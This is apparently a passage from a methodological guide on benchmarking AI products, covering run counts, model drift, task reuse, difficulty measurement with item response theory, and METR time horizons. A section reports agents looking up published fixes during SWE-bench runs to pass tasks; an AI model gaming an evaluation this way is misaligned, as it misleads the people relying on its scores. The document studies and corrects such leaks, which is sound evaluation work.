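The number of runs needed depends heavily on what the auditor wants to tell apart. For 250 quite different questions put to three chatbots, $\sigma_b^2$ was 0.414 and $\sigma_w^2$ was 0.080 on a log scale, so a single run of each was enough. For five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts, the figures were 0.006 and 0.082. The formula then gives more than 50 runs, and the pilot was too small to establish whether even that would be enough. Comparing two versions of a product on one task is much more like the second case. Żatuchin calculates that detecting even a large difference between two conditions on one prompt takes 15 to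 25 runs of each, and that five runs of each would usually miss it.

The protocol's first version recommended fixed numbers of runs, such as five to seven for exploratory work. Żatuchin withdrew these numbers because they were based on artificial data, which the analysis software had loaded in place of the real answers. Żatuchin is also affiliated with a company that uses the protocol in a commercial product. But the formula is a standard one from educational and psychological measurement, and it predicted reliability correctly in 37 of 39 checks on data from other research groups. The pilot is therefore worth copying without the old fixed numbers.

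### Frozen versions and live services

The maker of the email program can freeze its draft button by keeping a copy with the same model, hidden instructions and settings, and blocking updates to it. The team should test this copy when it wants to know whether a new prompt improves the drafts, because nothing else will change between the two tests. Customers, though, get the live service, with its updates, filters and slow periods. Somebody choosing between two email programs should test both live in the same week, alternating between them so that a temporary server problem doesn't decide the result. Anthropic's engineers say they have seen pass rates change with the time of day, though they have not measured the effect. They suggest spreading runs over several days and different times of day.

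Freezing is also incomplete if the model runs on someone else's servers. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of every agent and the name of every model, but point out that the provider could still change the software behind a name at any time. Żatuchin lists some possible changes, including less precise arithmetic, a new safety filter and a different way of routing requests, which a provider could make without changing the version number.

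Comparing early runs with late ones can show such drift. Żatuchin did this with another group's data, in which ChatGPT had answered the same political questions 100 times. The answers had shifted in 16% of the combinations of question and assigned persona. The same test found no shifts for a set of neutral questions. Żatuchin's own check covered only 36 minutes, which is too short to reveal much.

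Harness updates are public but very frequent. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular harnesses publish more than two releases a day, and their own experiments used several releases of Claude Code. Researchers running a month-long study will have to block updates or accept that the product changed during testing.

Once a company withdraws a hosted version, nobody outside the company can run it again. Models with downloadable weights are safer because a team can keep a copy. For everything else, the team should save each answer with its date, version, settings and score. This is especially important when an AI model grades the answers. The AI Consumer Index uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge, and if Google retires that model, the index's makers will need a new one. If they have saved the old answers, they could grade them all again, although they could not ask the old products new questions.

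Anthropic says it uses fixed tests on Claude Code alongside monitoring and A/B tests of the live product. It warns that teams without fixed tests cannot tell a real decline from noise.

### What reuse costs

Repeating the same task requires new participants, because practice makes people faster. Anyone who took part in Google's trial is unsuitable for the next round, and so are colleagues who have heard about the task. A company of Google's size can find new people, but a small firm that tests on the same 40 customers may run out after one trial.

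A model's training data may include web pages with the task and its solution, or an agent may look up the solution during the test. Looking it up leaves traces in the records of a run. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, examined records of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and found that the agent had retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor removed the change history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Liu and Han discarded their early runs with web access, in which DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix in 71% of attempts.

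Leaks raise scores by less than such percentages suggest. Opus had copied the answer to about 55% of all the tasks but lost only 14 points when it couldn't copy, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks anyway. Dan and colleagues found much the same. When they blocked GitHub, a leading model still solved 237 of the 351 tasks whose solutions it had copied from the site. Leaks can still seriously distort comparisons between models. Closing the leak lowered the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0% and widened its gap to Opus from about 12 points to 19.

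### Hidden tasks or open ones?

Cutting off the internet stops an agent from looking up answers, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in training. The main remedy is to use held-out tasks, which the benchmark's makers never publish. The AI Consumer Index bases its rankings only on 400 held-out tasks. It publishes another 80 tasks with their grading criteria, along with the software that runs the test, so outsiders can see what the tasks look like and repeat the procedure on the public ones.

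Comparing scores on the two sets also helps detect whether a model was trained on the public tasks. All ten models in the first round scored somewhat higher on the public set, which the makers attribute to its tasks being slightly easier. If a later model scores far higher than those models did on the public set but no higher on the hidden one, its developers have probably trained it on the published tasks, deliberately or not. The hidden set isn't fully secret, because testing a hosted model means sending the questions to the company that runs it. A careful team will check what that company may do with them and replace some tasks from time to time.

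When tasks are hidden, readers have to trust the people who wrote them, and the faults found in public benchmarks show why that is uncomfortable. SWE-Bench Pro was already widely used before Dan and colleagues began their work, yet two-thirds of its public tasks needed repair or removal. Other groups were finding faults in it at the same time, because anyone could read the tasks. Outsiders can't check the Consumer Index's 400 tasks in this way. Public tasks also let others check a company's claims. Epoch AI, a research group, reran GPQA on models from several developers and found that most of the developers' published scores were close to its own.

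Most product teams are better off keeping the scored tasks private and publishing a few similar ones with the full instructions, scoring rule and settings. An outside reviewer with no stake in the result can inspect the private set and try some of the tasks. Once a private task becomes public, the team should stop using it to compare new products, but keep it as an example of how the test works.

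## How hard should a benchmark task be?

A repeatable task doesn't help you choose between two products if both pass it every time. This is called a *ceiling effect*. The opposite is a *floor effect*, where nearly every product fails. In both cases, the scores are so close together that they barely show real differences in quality.

### Ceilings and floors

*SimGuide* (2026) gives an example of a ceiling effect. It compares ways of telling a planning agent about its user's preferences, using one benchmark and three models. All five comparisons gave statistically significant differences with Llama 3.3 70B, but only three did with GPT-4o and two with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude had perfect scores on most tasks under four of the six conditions. Some of the gaps may really have shrunk, since a stronger model may need less help, but with so many perfect scores, the benchmark could hardly have detected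 those that remained.

Ceilings are common among model benchmarks, though it is hard to say how common. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, meaning the gap between the first and fifth models was small compared with the statistical uncertainty. But their formula uses the square root of the number of questions, so it treats a benchmark of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. With scores around 90%, such a benchmark would rate as highly saturated if the top five models were within 2.5 points of each other, or about six ordinary standard errors. When Akhtar and colleagues changed this setting, only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. A benchmark can also rate as highly saturated because the leading models all have the same low score.

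*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against trials that test human experts on tasks they already do almost perfectly. The AI can't raise their scores, so the trial will find no benefit even if the same AI would help them with harder tasks.

Savings in time on task are also harder to detect when the task is too easy. Suppose reading an email takes 40 seconds with or without AI, and a draft button halves the time spent writing the reply. If the reply takes 10 seconds to write by hand, the button saves 5 seconds out of 50, or 10%. If the reply takes three minutes, the button saves 90 seconds out of 220, or 41%. Detecting the smaller saving would take about 25 times as many people, by the sample-size formula for log times.

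If a task is too long for many people to finish, a time limit can make AI's time saving look smaller than it is. Suppose times vary as much as in Google's trial, and the typical engineer needs 100 minutes without AI and 79 with it, a saving of 21%. A 90-minute limit would stop about 56% of the engineers without AI and 43% of those with it. If the researchers record 90 minutes for everyone they stop, the averages are 76 and 69 minutes, and the saving looks like 9%. If they leave those people out, it looks like 7%.

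In *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, Feitelson (2021) suggests a generous time limit. He also describes treating an unsuccessful attempt as a *censored* time, where the researcher knows only that the person would have needed longer than the time recorded. Medical statisticians have standard methods for such data, because many patients are still alive when a study ends. In any case, a team should report how many people finished.

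A task can also be too easy for one group and hard enough for another. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) asked 50 product designers and 50 product managers to make three changes to a mock social media app. Half of each group could use Figma Make, an AI tool that edits designs from written requests. The tool saved managers time on the less complex changes, but it saved designers time only on the most complex one, probably because they already make simple changes quickly.

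The evidence for this is thin. Each condition had only 25 people per role, and everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice may account for part of the pattern. Stewart and colleagues, who work for Figma, also analyzed times only for people who finished. If the AI helped slower people to finish, their times would have made the AI look less useful.

### The Rasch model

To say how hard a task should be, it helps to put difficulty and ability on the same scale. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, does this. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, published in 1960, which gives the chance of passing as

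$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of the person or product and $b$ is the difficulty of the task. Only the difference between them matters. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher it is 73%, and if ability is one unit lower it is 27%.

*CWE-bench* (2026) fitted this model to the results of 11 agents that each tried 250 security tasks four times. On the task of median difficulty, the model predicts a pass rate of 77% for the top group of agents (which includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra), 61% for the middle group and 42% for the bottom group. So the same task is fairly easy for some current agents and fairly hard for others.

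The Rasch model also shows how much one run reveals about ability. A small increase in ability raises the pass rate by $P(1-P)$ times that increase. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is also $P(1-P)$. Statisticians square the first quantity and divide it by the second, which leaves

$$I = P(1-P)$$

The *information* in one run is the pass rate multiplied by the failure rate. It is highest, at 0.25, when the pass rate is 50%. It is still 0.21 at 30% or 70%, but falls to about half the maximum at 15% or 85%. At 95% it is 0.0475, so the team learns only about a fifth as much from a run as it would from a task with a 50% pass rate.

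Suppose two email programs have abilities of 1.0 and 1.5. The earlier formula for comparing two groups gives the number of runs each program needs for 80% power. Here, each program's variance is $P(1-P)$, and $d$ is the gap between their pass rates.

| Task difficulty | Weaker product passes | Stronger product passes | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95% | 97% | 1,760 |
| −1 | 88% | 92% | 730 |
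| 0 | 73% | 82% | 360 |
| 1.25 | 44% | 56% | 250 |
| 2.5 | 18% | 27% | 360 |
| 4.5 | 3% | 5% | 1,760 |

When products pass a task almost every time, their results vary less by chance, but the gap between them shrinks much faster, from 12.4 percentage points at difficulty 1.25 to 1.8 points at difficulty −2. The table also shows that the pass rate needn't be exactly 50%. Compared with the best case, a task that the products pass 73% and 82% of the time needs less than half as many extra runs as one they pass 88% and 92% of the time.

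The same arithmetic applies to studies of people. Detecting the gap in missed facts from the phone study, 13% by hand against 18% with the whole-reply tool, would take about 820 separate replies of each kind. If the emails were hard enough that the same difference in ability put the two rates on either side of 50%, about 420 of each would be enough.

A pass rate near 50% is not enough by itself, because a coin toss has one too. The two-parameter model, which Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, trace to the psychometrician Frederic Lord, adds a *discrimination* parameter $a$:

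$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The higher $a$ is, the more sharply the task separates strong products from weak ones. The information becomes $a^2P(1-P)$. At difficulty 1.25, the two email programs would need about 60 runs each if $a$ were 2, but about 1,000 if it were 0.5. Vague instructions or an erratic judge lower $a$, so fixing them may save more runs than adjusting the difficulty.

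### Selecting tasks that 30% to 70% of agents pass

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes saving money by testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. According to the paper, one run of GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants, typically cost $140 and could cost as much as $2,829. Ndzomga chose the 30% to 70% range in advance, aiming to cut the number of tasks by about half. A wider range of 15% to 85% would keep every task with at least about half the maximum information.

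Ndzomga tried the rule on published results from eight agent benchmarks. Each test used some agents to select tasks, then checked the ranking on others. The held-out agents were a single agent, all those using one harness, or those submitted later. Ndzomga measured success by Spearman's rank correlation with the order on the full benchmark. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

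On seven of the benchmarks, the rule cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%, reducing the total from 1,006 to 373. The rank correlation averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87. Random selections of the same size averaged about 0.88 on these benchmarks, but an unlucky one could score as low as 0.54. Choosing the hardest tasks was much worse, averaging 0.64 across all eight benchmarks, because agents that fail every task can't be ranked against each other. Choosing the easiest tasks worked nearly as well as choosing those of middling difficulty. On half of the benchmarks, the two selections were almost the same because few tasks were truly easy.

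These correlations are a little inflated because the selected tasks are also part of the full benchmark. Tasks that almost every system passes or fails barely affect the full ranking, so the tasks of middling difficulty largely determine it. The result is useful because it shows that a team can reproduce a leaderboard with fewer tasks, but it doesn't show that the leaderboard ranks systems correctly.

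A ranking with a high rank correlation can also put close rivals in the wrong order. With the best selection method for each benchmark, about 90% of pairs of agents kept their order even when the test used an unfamiliar harness. The other 10% were probably mostly pairs of agents with similar ability, which a buyer is most likely to be choosing between. Scores on the selected tasks also don't predict scores on the full set well, so Ndzomga recommends publishing only the ranking.

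The rule failed on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. Most of its 65 tasks were too hard, so only four were in the range, and the rank correlation fell to 0.74. If fewer than 10% of tasks qualify, Ndzomga advises widening the range to 25–75% and then, if necessary, to 15–85%, though SciCode would probably still be a bad candidate.

Someone has to run the full benchmark first to find out which tasks qualify. Ndzomga says 5 to 10 agents are enough for a usable first selection, but a stable one needs about 15. With ten agents, a task that only 15% of agents can pass still has an 18% chance of being selected by luck. For a company that will test only three or four products, the rule would take more work than it saves.

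The selection of tasks also gets worse over time. This happened on Terminal-Bench, where 51 agents joined the original 50 within three and a half months, although the rule for choosing tasks kept working. A sudden jump in ability can bring agents close to the maximum score on many of the chosen tasks at once. Ndzomga suggests keeping the selection fixed, running the full benchmark occasionally, and choosing again if the rank correlation between the two drops below 0.75. That threshold seems too lenient, since at 0.75 more than a fifth of pairs of agents would typically be in the wrong order.

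The range should also fit the products being compared. If most of the earlier agents were weak and half of them passed a task, two strong new agents may both pass it nearly every time.

### When easy or very hard tasks are better

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends separate capability and regression tests. Capability tests should start with a low pass rate, to leave room for improvement. Regression tests check that a new version can still do what the old one could, and should have a pass rate near 100%.

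The second recommendation appears to contradict the Rasch model, in which easy tasks carry little information. But a regression is often a specific fault rather than a slight loss of general ability. Suppose an update makes the draft button ignore the customer's details in a fifth of its replies. On an email it used to get right 98% of the time, the pass rate falls to about 78%, and about 40 runs of each version are enough to detect the drop. On an email it used to get right 50% of the time, the pass rate falls to 40%, and detecting the drop takes about 385 runs of each version. An easy task therefore needs far fewer runs to find this fault, though a task of medium difficulty would still be better at revealing a slight general decline.

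Very hard tasks are useless for ranking today's products but may be useful next year. According to Anthropic, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 30% to over 80% within a year, so a test that began suitably hard ended close to its ceiling. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests used short, one-step tasks, while the model had improved on longer ones. On *CWE-bench*, even the strongest agent has a predicted success rate below 50% on 66 of the 250 tasks, which leaves some room for scores to rise.

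A task that no model passes may be broken. Anthropic says this is the usual explanation when a leading model fails all of many attempts. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the correct answer was listed as 96.124991. With the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Before keeping a very hard task, a team should check that someone can solve it and that the solution passes the grader.

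Neither kind of test necessarily resembles the work users do. Suppose one email program gets 95% of simple emails and 40% of difficult ones right, while another gets 92% and 60%. For a customer whose email is 90% simple, the first program is slightly better, with 89.5% right overall against 88.8%. But on a test with equal numbers of simple and difficult emails, the second would score higher, with 76% against 67.5%.

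The Rasch model rules out such a reversal because, under it, the more capable product is more likely to succeed on every task. AI models don't always fit this pattern. Luo and colleagues found two with almost identical total scores on 5,761 questions, but one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction.

In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that a benchmark's mix of difficulty should match its intended use. If nobody knows the right mix, they recommend spreading the tasks evenly from easy to hard. By their measure, 10 of 25 popular benchmarks were far from an even spread. Most product teams can do better than this default by sampling their users' real work.

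Sun and colleagues also found that eight of the benchmarks had no tasks in at least a tenth of the difficulty range. They proved that if an AI model improves only within such a gap, no number of repeated runs is guaranteed to reveal it. But they estimated the tasks' difficulty using the Rasch model, which assumes that greater ability raises the chance of success on tasks of every difficulty. An improvement confined to one narrow band of difficulty can occur only where that assumption is wrong, so the proof doesn't show how much progress real benchmarks miss.

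More direct evidence supports keeping some variety in difficulty. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) reports that choosing tasks only for how informative they are tends to pick very hard tasks that resemble each other, which makes it harder to estimate an agent's score on the full benchmark. Its method therefore selects tasks from every level of difficulty. Ndzomga found that a similar spread made rankings slightly worse. Both results can hold, because a task that every agent passes adds to their scores without affecting their ranking.

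### Matching difficulty to purpose

| Purpose | Suitable difficulty |
|---|---|
| Rank two similar products | Both pass roughly 30% to 70% of runs |
| Measure what AI adds to people's work | Most people can finish without AI, but need long enough to leave time to save; for a pass-or-fail score, about half pass |
| Catch faults in a new version | The current version passes nearly every run |
| Track progress for a year or more | Mostly middling tasks, plus some that products usually fail but a person has solved |
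| Decide whether a product is good enough to use | The same mix as in users' real work |

These pass rates have to come from trying the tasks on suitable people or products, because a task's author is a poor judge of how hard others will find it. The rates will change as products improve. Anthropic moves capability tasks that have become easy into the regression set, where they are still useful.

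A team with several purposes should report a separate score for each set of tasks. If the two email programs with abilities of 1.0 and 1.5 did half their runs on tasks of difficulty −2 and half on tasks of difficulty 1.25, their combined scores would differ by about 7 points, compared with 12 on the harder tasks alone. Each program would then need about 440 runs, instead of 250, to show which was better.

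## How can the difficulty of a task be measured?

Every measure of a task's difficulty depends on who tries the task or who judges it. Researchers have four main methods. For the late-order email, they might give results like these:

| Method | Procedure | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rubric | Two colleagues score the email on a written scale | 5 points out of 9 |
| Panel of AI systems | Several AI products answer it, and the team counts the failures | 40% fail |
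| Human time | Several people answer it without AI | 8 minutes |
| Demand ratings | A judge rates how much of each ability it requires | Tact 3, spatial reasoning 0 |

The methods can disagree about which of two emails is harder, and they differ greatly in cost.

### Expert rubrics

A rubric is a written guide that tells a judge how many points to give. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, used one to rate 30 tasks in which AI agents try to rediscover the findings of published AI research. The agent gets the research question but not the original experiment or its conclusion. Each task gets from 1 to 3 points on three axes:

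- *Conceptual decomposition.* A task gets 1 point if one obvious test will answer the question, and 3 if the agent has to reframe the problem or plan a study in several stages.
- *Confound control.* A task gets 1 point if a simple comparison is enough, and 3 if a simple comparison would probably mislead.
- *Analysis.* A task gets 1 point if it needs a single standard measure, and 3 if it needs complex estimates or checks.

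Tasks with 3 or 4 points are Easy, those with 5 or 6 are Medium, and those with 7 to 9 are Hard. One task, which gets the minimum of 3 points, is to find out whether a model's accuracy depends on where in a long text the relevant information is. Another is to find out whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs for some racial groups. It gets 8 points, partly because the agent has to remove every hint of race from the patients' notes and then add back one label at a time.

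The rubric appears to work well. Four agents averaged 60 out of 100 on Easy tasks, 43 on Medium ones and 23 on Hard ones. Wang, Bai and colleagues say they assigned the labels independently of the agents' performance.

The fit is surprisingly close, though. All 11 Hard tasks had lower averages than all 12 Medium ones, even though repeating the runs would typically move an average by several points. Tasks with 5 rubric points averaged 42 and tasks with 6 averaged 44, but tasks with 7 averaged only 24. With a good rubric, scores should decline gradually rather than drop suddenly at the boundary between two labels. A team that uses a rubric should finish its ratings before anyone sees a result, and two people should rate the tasks separately to check that they agree.

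Some individual ratings were also far off. The task with the highest average score, 75, was rated Medium by the rubric. On one task rated Easy, Claude Code scored 83 and the other three agents scored between 14 and 26, so no single label could have been right for all four.

Rating a task's difficulty with a rubric takes a few minutes and can be done before the product exists. A rubric is therefore useful for choosing which emails to pilot, but it can't replace the pilot.

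### Pass rates on a panel of AI systems

Trying the tasks on several AI systems is more objective. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EVOCOWORK*, did this for a benchmark of 240 office tasks. It has 60 tasks each for presentations, documents, spreadsheets and jobs that combine several kinds of file. A panel of AI systems attempted every task, and software scored the files they produced, with an AI judge assessing the appearance of some of them. The difficulty of a task is

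$$d = 1 - \bar{r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the panel's average score on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Liu, Chen and colleagues then ranked the 60 tasks of each kind and labelled the easiest 20% Easy, the next 30% Medium, the next 30% Hard and the hardest 20% Expert. The panel doesn't change, so a task keeps its label when new models come out.

The panel consists of one model, Claude Sonnet 5, run once in each of three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands). Three attempts are too few to estimate a task's true pass rate precisely. Even if all three pass, the Wilson interval runs from 44% to 100%. EvoCowork's partial scores give more information than a pass or a fail, but the three attempts also share one model's weaknesses. If Sonnet 5 is bad at tables of contents, every task with a table of contents will look hard.

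Among the document tasks, all 12 Expert tasks and some of the Hard ones scored zero in all three attempts. The researchers could not use these scores to rank the tasks by difficulty, so they broke the ties by type of work and, if necessary, by task ID. Sonnet 5 scored 8 out of 100 on the 12 Expert tasks in a fourth harness.

The labels also don't mean the same thing for every kind of file. With Sonnet 5, Claude Code scored 97 on Easy presentations but only 72 on Easy jobs with several kinds of file. Cutting a ranked list at fixed points always produces some Easy tasks and some Expert ones, however hard the whole set is.

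The difficulty labels are based on Sonnet 5's results, so a fair test of them needs a different model. Liu, Chen and colleagues used GLM 5.3, which comes from another company. In Claude Code, it scored 83 on Easy tasks, 54 on Medium, 24 on Hard and 11 on Expert, so the labels work as broad categories. They are less reliable in detail, because in OpenHands GLM 5.3 scored higher on Expert documents (21) than on Hard ones (10).

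A panel's results also depend on the scoring software. An empty submission should score zero, but it did so on only 27 of the 60 spreadsheet tasks and got some credit or a penalty on the rest. If the software gives too much credit, a task will look easy whichever panel is used.

A product team that uses this method should include models from several developers and run each model more than once. Ndzomga recommends about 15 agents for a stable selection of tasks, which would be a reasonable target.

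### Human working time

Minutes and hours are easier to understand than points or pass rates. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, uses them to measure both tasks and models. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, has an AI agent attempt all the tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

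where $P$ is the AI's chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, $h$, is the length of task at which the AI succeeds half the time. This is the two-parameter model from the previous section, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. If $\beta$ were 1, using natural logarithms, an AI with a two-hour horizon would pass 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

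The horizon is not the time the AI spends working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR gets most of its data on how long tasks take humans by hiring skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally have the same instructions and tools as the AI and try to finish as quickly as possible. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid extra for speed or success, and people failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or took more than eight hours.

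METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is the ordinary mean on a log scale. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the result is two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

These times contain several kinds of error:

- The professionals are new to the project, so they probably take longer than someone who does similar work every day. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers.
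- People who fail don't count, although they would probably have needed longer than those who succeeded. The previous section described the same problem with time limits.
- Individuals differ a lot. If times vary as much as in Google's trial, the 95% interval around the average of three people runs from less than half of that average to more than double it.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how much such errors matter. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate of the horizons, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles every human time also doubles every horizon, so it leaves the growth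 rate unchanged.

A team can easily measure for itself how long people take to do short tasks. If an email takes 15 minutes to answer, ten people need two and a half hours in total. If a task takes a 40-hour week, ten people would need 400 hours, and some of them would fail.

### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. By early 2026, the best models could do most of its long tasks. In January, METR increased its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This reduced the uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5, with the upper end of the confidence interval falling from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

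In February, METR was already describing the larger set of tasks as "nearly saturated". Understanding AI, a newsletter, reported that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. The model failed so few tasks that METR could hardly tell how much longer a task would have to be for the model to fail it.

Small decisions in the analysis also matter more near a benchmark's ceiling. In March, METR reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. In May, it warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

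METR's latest position, from November, is that measuring what models can do has become more difficult (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR has added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, and others that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

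Longer tasks will let benchmarks measure more capable models for a while, but the time people spend on an open-ended task doesn't show how hard it is to do well. For example, one person can spend a week designing an excellent evaluation while another spends the same time on a worthless one.

### Rating the abilities a task demands

Unlike the methods above, which give each task one number, demand ratings give it several, which can help explain why a product fails. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues described the best-known system, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Nature, 2026).

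ADeLe has 18 rubrics. Some cover mental abilities, such as understanding language, some cover knowledge of particular subjects, and others cover incidental features that make a question harder, such as its length or how difficult the answer is to guess. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the scale as running from 0 (a negligible demand) to "5+" (a demand beyond the highest level the rubric describes). The first version of ADeLe applies the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. An AI model does the rating, because almost 290,000 ratings are too many for people to do.

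Researchers can then plot how often a model succeeds at each level of each demand. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, these plots link failures to particular weaknesses and help predict performance on new tasks. An email team might learn that its draft button handles complicated facts well but fails when a customer is upset and doesn't say so directly.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, adapted the method to workplace tasks. They wrote rubrics for 18 abilities and had two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate nearly 20,000 benchmark questions from 0 to 5. The models' ratings barely agreed for Attention and Inhibitory Control, which includes ignoring distractions, and for Prospective Memory, which means remembering to do something later. The researchers dropped both abilities because the rank correlation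 between the ratings was at most 0.09 for each.

This was reasonable, since ratings that depend so heavily on the rater are of little use. But both abilities matter at work. Someone handling email has to ignore irrelevant messages in a long thread and remember to send the follow-up they promised. The remaining ratings don't measure whether a task requires these abilities.

For the 16 abilities the researchers kept, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. The raters came within one level of each other on at least 74% of questions for every ability, but this is easy to achieve when most questions are at similar levels. Two AI models can also agree and both be wrong, so a team should compare some of the ratings with those of people who know the work.

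Many demands also occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a failure. Prunty and colleagues therefore merged the 16 abilities into eight. After the merge, 97% of the questions were at level 1 or 2 for language, and none reached level 5 for any of the eight abilities. Such questions can't show how well an AI handles very demanding work.

To predict success on a whole task, the researchers also need a rule for combining abilities. Suppose a product's skill at handling facts exceeds what an email requires by 2 units, but its tact falls short by 1 unit. If strengths can make up for weaknesses, the average margin is 0.5, which gives a 62% chance of success in the Rasch model. If success depends only on the weakest ability, the margin is −1, which gives a 27% chance. Prunty and colleagues use a formula with a setting that can be adjusted to either extreme or anywhere between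 them.

Rating every task in a company would have been impractical, so the researchers asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most for their main activities. The study therefore doesn't measure the difficulty of individual workplace tasks. If an employee reports that answering complaints depends mostly on understanding people, that doesn't show whether a particular complaint needs a little understanding or a lot.

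### Does human time predict difficulty for AI?

If tasks that take people longer were always harder for AI, a team could time a few colleagues and skip the panel. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested how closely the two are related. They collected AI systems' passes and failures on five benchmarks, including METR's original 170 tasks, and used the two-parameter model to estimate each task's difficulty for AI. (Epoch AI has used a similar method to compare whole benchmarks.) They then fitted a straight line to METR's tasks:

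$$\log t = c + k\,b$$

where $t$ is human time, $b$ is difficulty for AI, and $c$ and $k$ are constants. One extra unit of difficulty went with 2.26 times as much human time, so two extra units went with about five times as much.

The line accounted for 81% of the variation in log time. This is a strong relationship, but METR's tasks range from single steps on a computer to many hours of research, and almost any sensible measure would separate those. If the times in a set of tasks typically differ from the average by a factor of ten, a line that explains 81% of the variation will still typically be off by a factor of 2.7. That is accurate enough to tell a five-minute task from a five-hour one, but not to tell which of two email tasks would take longer.

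The relationship was weaker on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, where predictions from METR's line explained 45% of the variation in human times. Liu, Gala and colleagues stress that 92% of the predictions were between half and double the recorded human time. Both figures can be true only if the human times were fairly similar. If the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, guessing the average time for every challenge would have put about 80% of the guesses in the same range.

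They also left out every Cybench challenge that no model solved, because the method can't estimate its difficulty reliably. This was necessary, but it removes the clearest possible disagreements, such as a challenge that people solve in ten minutes and AI never solves.

The method gives odd results for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations. It estimates that the most common tasks would take people about 4 to 15 minutes. This seems very short for tasks that professionals designed to reflect their real work, many of which involve producing finished files. This kind of work may be easier for AI than the time people need for it would suggest. Another possible reason is that the AI judge, which had no expert answers to compare against, was too lenient.

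Even among METR's own tasks, those that take people longer are not always much harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between time and difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take them 30, but it rose steadily outside that range. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

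This matters for product teams because much office work takes between 2 and 30 minutes. METR's tasks are mostly technical, so the range of task lengths over which success rates stay flat may be different for email. But a team shouldn't assume that its draft button will do worse on an email that takes people 20 minutes to write than on one that takes 5.

Tasks of similar length can also differ widely in difficulty for the same model. METR describes a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. A team that picked one of these tasks for its length alone could easily end up with one the agent always passes or always fails.

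### Tasks for people who use AI

None of these measures directly shows how difficult a task is for a person working with AI. Liu, Gala and colleagues leave such a measure for future work, but most product benchmarks need one.

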